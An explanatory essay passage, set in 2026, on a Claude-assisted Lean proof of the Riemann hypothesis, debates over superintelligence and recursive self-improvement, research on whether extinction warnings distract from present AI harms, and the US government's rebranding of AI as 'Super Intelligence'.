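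In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It failed, but Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that it raised the known lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. A lower bound is a value that a quantity can't fall below, and raising it can be good mathematics even if the original question stays open. Anthropic acknowledged this in its own post and didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

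The November result was a proof of the hypothesis itself. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method depends on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge reports replacing it with a series of linked transformations and credits Claude with calculating how many the argument needed. He wrote that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

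A computer check can mislead if the checking program has a bug and accepts a false step, or if the code correctly proves something other than the Riemann hypothesis. To guard against bugs, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, ran several independently written checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. To check that the code proved the right theorem, they used two separate tools to compare the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November they certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct.

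The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) said that a few extra checks were still running the next day and that the completed ones had found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the log. Earlier in the year, he was quoted in the magazine article *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* as saying that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet".

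Although the proof has been certified, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided by early December whether its rules, written before such AI existed, allow an award. The rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These open questions about understanding and the prize are not reasons to doubt the proof.

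A person and an AI together solved the best-known open problem in mathematics, and the AI supplied some of the decisive ideas. This is very strong evidence of mathematical ability, but it isn't an instance of recursive self-improvement, because the work produced a theorem rather than an improved version of Claude.

### What people made of the proof

Wang drew the broadest conclusions. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his argument that AI's top marks in a school mathematics competition in late 2024 showed that it had already exceeded the raw mental demands of everyday engineering and business. He argues that the Riemann proof shows that it now exceeds those of nearly every field, and he therefore expects models to be able to automate all AI research. According to Omni's *AI-chefen*, he added that many physicists would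 call the atomic bomb easy homework by comparison.

The first step of Wang's argument undermines its conclusion. If AI had the raw intelligence for everyday engineering in 2024, it should by now be doing such work alone. Yet OpenAI's figures show that its models still need help with some research tasks of under 15 minutes. Wang attributes the delay to missing "domain-specific knowledge, context, know-how". AI research needs those too, so passing a test of raw intelligence doesn't show that AI can do that research without people.

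Yudkowsky made a narrower and better argument. In a post that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes improving AI. The strength of this argument depends on how much of AI research can be tested as quickly and exactly as a proof in Lean.

He also pointed out that people had named this problem, years in advance, as a warning sign of dangerous AI. This answers the suspicion that commentators choose whichever feat AI happens to have achieved. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before it appeared they still expected it in about 2035. Zvi cautions that many of them rarely update their answers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. The miss was still large. Similar misses across many fields would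 support Vinge's claim that people are losing the ability to see ahead, but this one is evidence from a single field. At least one person did better: in December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet that a proof would arrive by the end of 2026, and he won $200.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers two readings of the proof. It may mean that superintelligence is close, or the skill behind it may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so that a model can settle the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI's uneven record in other areas favours the second reading for now. But mathematics and code are also the skills that AI research uses most, so an AI that excelled only at those could speed up its own development long before it became good at other tasks.

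Some news reports described the wrong result, and others made errors about the right one. Outlook India's report on Wang's post gave the August bound as the example of recent progress and said that the hypothesis "remains unsolved". Its readers would have thought that Meta's AI chief was announcing superintelligence when the latest progress was an increase in a percentage. Common Dreams, in an article about a post that Wang wrote the day after the certification, had the right result but called it unverified. Alpöge's note had jokingly mentioned a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages. He later apologised for the figure, but in December The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave it as the length of his solution.

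Some sceptics made the opposite mistake. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, describes how Jennifer Nielsen, who says she is a physics graduate student, claimed on the day of the announcement to have found a possibly fatal flaw. Accounts with large followings shared her claim with people who already believed that AI companies exaggerate everything. On 23 November, two days after the Lean and Mathlib groups had certified the proof, she wrote that the code "does not prove Riemann".

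## Who uses the claim, for what purpose and with what effect

AI companies have a financial motive to talk about superintelligence, and many of the people who shared Nielsen's post already suspected them of acting on it. Politicians, campaigners and people who hope to live for centuries also use the idea, often to argue for opposite things.

### What people want from it

Companies use the claim to justify spending. In February 2025, Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, notes that such predictions help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computer hardware and its power supply. A $10 billion data centre looks like a much better investment if it will do much of the world's office work than if it will only run a slightly better chatbot.

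The idea probably also helps AI companies hire. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies betting on them.

Politicians on both sides of the argument over regulating AI expect it to become enormously powerful. Senator Sanders wants to ban work on superintelligence because he thinks it too dangerous to build. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the penalty would match the one for illegally developing nuclear weapons. President Trump wants the technology left unregulated. In a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he called it the greatest technological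 change since the Industrial Revolution and opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Trump also uses it to describe a contest between nations. "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). That would make sense if an intelligence explosion gave one country a lead that other countries couldn't close by copying.

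Others use the idea to warn about AI. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Kurzweil, by contrast, offers hope. He wrote in 2005 that the singularity would transform the whole cycle of human life, "including death itself". *Time* magazine headlined a long 2011 article about his forecasts "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

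### The charge that it is marketing

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies talk this way because they have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". According to Kersting, a company says its technology is so dangerous that only the company can be trusted to operate it, and everyone else then depends on the company.

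Barfield also cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. So in early 2025 most of these specialists disagreed with the companies' forecasts. This disagreement isn't evidence that the executives disbelieved their own forecasts, since it would also appear if optimists chose to work at the companies.

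Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock-market launch. This may be a legal precaution, since investors can sue a company that omits a known risk, and lawyers therefore tend to list even remote ones. A cynic could also read it as a boast about how powerful the product is, but the disclosure is weak evidence for either reading.

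Critics can also end up helping the companies with their marketing. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the seller's claims about a product but presents its effects as harmful. Suppose a company says that its chatbot will soon replace every lawyer. A critic who warns of mass unemployment among lawyers repeats the company's claim instead of checking whether the chatbot can draft a sound contract. Journalists would do well to check such claims, but calling a warning criti-hype doesn't refute it, because the warning is correct if the chatbot really can replace lawyers.

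El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a broader accusation. He argues that talk of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably final, mainly distracts people from the power that a few companies already have. He names three effects:

- officials spend their time on rules for machines that don't exist;
- the largest companies present themselves as the only safe developers, and so escape competition and privacy law;
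- the public puts up with present harms as the price of preventing an apocalypse.

El Louadi calls these effects "observable" but measures none of them. He argues in more detail that no intelligence explosion had begun by late 2025, but his two charts are weaker evidence than they appear. The first shows AI improving smoothly, without accelerating. He calculated that line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes smooth improvement, so it could not have shown AI speeding up its own development. The second shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

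The marketing theory also doesn't explain where the idea came from. Good's paper came out fifty years before OpenAI was founded, and Vinge had no AI company. The companies took up an existing idea, though they could still be exploiting it now.

Some of the people giving warnings also have little commercial interest in AI. Yoshua Bengio has spent most of his career at a university, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. A financial interest in AI also doesn't reliably lead people to emphasize its risks. Jensen Huang played them down while running Nvidia, which sells most AI chips.

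When a drug company says that its drug works, regulators ask for trial results that other people can check. They don't assume that the company is lying because it would profit. AI companies' claims about self-improvement should be treated the same way, so Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's report matters more than the words Anthropic's executives use.

### A movement and a faith

Some people have treated the singularity as a cause to work for. The word "singularitarian" dates from 1991 and first meant someone who believed in the idea, but it came to mean someone who tries to bring the singularity about safely. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote the "Singularitarian Principles" and co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. He wanted to speed up the singularity, but within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent,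 and he turned to the question of how to make it benevolent.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) treat singularitarianism as one of seven related movements, which they call "TESCREAL", an acronym of the movements' names. The others include transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that their vision of a perfected future drives the race to build AGI. They add that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, as they can one built for a definite task.

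The point about testing is strong whatever the history. The history is less useful for judging whether a singularity is possible, because a true idea can have disreputable origins. It can help explain why some wealthy people find the idea attractive, but it is less helpful for predicting what believers will do, since Kurzweil looks forward to the machines that Yudkowsky now wants nobody to build.

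A related criticism treats the singularity as a religious hope. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and similar writers follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a flawed world will soon be transformed into a perfect one and people will exchange their mortal bodies for better ones. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the idea "the rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven before the world ends. The journalist John Horgan quoted the phrase in 2008 when he dismissed the singularity as an escapist fantasy that distracted engineers from real problems. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts rest on data about the exponential growth of computing.

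The comparison suits Kurzweil's version best. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he has a personal reason to hope the singularity comes no later than that. People tend to examine a forecast less strictly when they badly want it to be true. But the comparison has little bearing on Good's loop, which doesn't involve eternal life. METR can try to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, and the answer doesn't depend on what anyone hopes.

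### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, also quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who thought that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". Some specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar worry. One said that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk doesn't necessarily lie there.

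In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the worry that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with opening sentences. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

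Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were, and how serious they would be. If the warnings distracted people from present harms, participants who had read headlines about threats to humanity should have rated present harms lower. The table shows how reading those headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

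| Rating | Study | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would be serious (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

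The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their worry about present harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

In the second study, however, people who had read about threats to humanity thought present harms would be less serious, by 0.42 points out of ten. The larger third study found no such effect, but it wasn't an exact repeat, because half of the participants in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American.

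*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Hoes for announcing the result with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom". As the post says, any bias on her part would have worked against the result, which makes it a little more convincing.

The experiments still cover only part of what the critics fear. Participants saw five headlines once, rather than reading such stories for years. They could also rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open the effect on research funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

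*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside such talk. This evidence can't rule out distraction, since there is no way to observe whether attention to present harms would have been greater if nobody had mentioned extinction.

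### What the public hears and what moves it

Studies of the news suggest that dramatic claims get a lot of space. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines and say that alarmist coverage of AI often matches existential-risk themes. *WHO and artificial intelligence* reports that academic writing and public debate mostly use "strong" narratives, which range from human-like machines to the singularity, rather than "weak" ones, which describe particular applications, such as a program that reads X-rays. These studies do not show how much of this material readers believe or act on.

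Search records suggest that few people act on the claim. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement, an open letter calling for a pause and the first international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

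Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Unlike ordinary ratings, this method forces people to choose between messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

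The researchers offer three psychological reasons for this. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test shows which messages did badly, but not which of these reasons is right. The first is doubtful on its own, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* raised public concern about nuclear war even though nuclear war is also a reminder of death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, but this reply relies on the third reason rather than the first.

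The test is also a limited guide to behaviour, because a theme can rank last of six and still worry people a great deal, and someone who finds a message compelling in a survey may never write to a politician. The researchers aren't neutral, because several work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI. But they take extinction seriously, so this can't have been their preferred result.

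They recommend that people who fear a catastrophe campaign on jobs and children, because public pressure on those subjects could lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. Campaigners who follow this advice may talk mostly about present harms, even though critics usually accuse them of distracting attention from those harms.

Polls give a different impression from the message test because their questions are different. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls from 2023 to 2025, about 60 percent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked well below war, climate change and unemployment as an important problem. The same person can express concern about losing control of AI when asked, but usually think about everyday matters such as rent.

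These polls came before the attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware cites a more recent one in which 79 percent of Americans put AI safety ahead of having the most advanced models, and 73 percent said they would resist a data centre in their neighbourhood. Opposition to data centres may have more political force than concern about safety. Tom's Hardware attributes the protests of 2026 mainly to electricity bills and noise, which people can notice without having an opinion about superintelligence.

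### "Super Intelligence" becomes an official term

Trump said in July 2025 that he couldn't stand the word "artificial" because the technology was "pure genius". Hendrix reports that Trump tried out "supreme intelligence" that December and held an online poll on names on 19 September 2026. Three days later, Trump told the United Nations that American documents would from then on say "Super Intelligence", or "SI".

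In an executive order signed on 29 September, he told the executive branch to use the new term as far as the law permits and to "not acknowledge" the old one. The same day, according to the Associated Press, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which covers internal controls and outside auditors.

Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, points out that academics have used the term "superintelligence" since the 1990s for machines that don't exist yet. Under the order, even a government spam filter counts as super intelligence. Anyone who says that superintelligence has arrived is therefore correct by the order's definition, and a voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban it might think he means ChatGPT.

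Tom's Hardware suggests that Trump sees AI's unpopularity as a branding problem. It is not yet known whether the new name will make people like AI more, but it has already changed what officials and executives say. Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg used the term on a call with Meta's investors. On 13 November, while a telecommunications failure kept all flights in the United States grounded, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary whether AI might be involved. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he said, then added that he couldn't rule anything out.

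China has been less willing to adopt the term "super intelligence". After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's own statement, as Reuters reported it, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reporter.gr notes that Xi had not commented publicly on the name and that his interpreters still said "artificial intelligence".

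The US and China have kept talking despite the two names. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

A more important difference appeared after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua, which Rediff also quotes, reported that Xi called on the two countries to ensure that "AI remains under human control", without limiting this to military use. That is a more general aim than the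 fairly specific American promise about weapons. Unless the two governments write a common text, either could later say it had agreed to something else.
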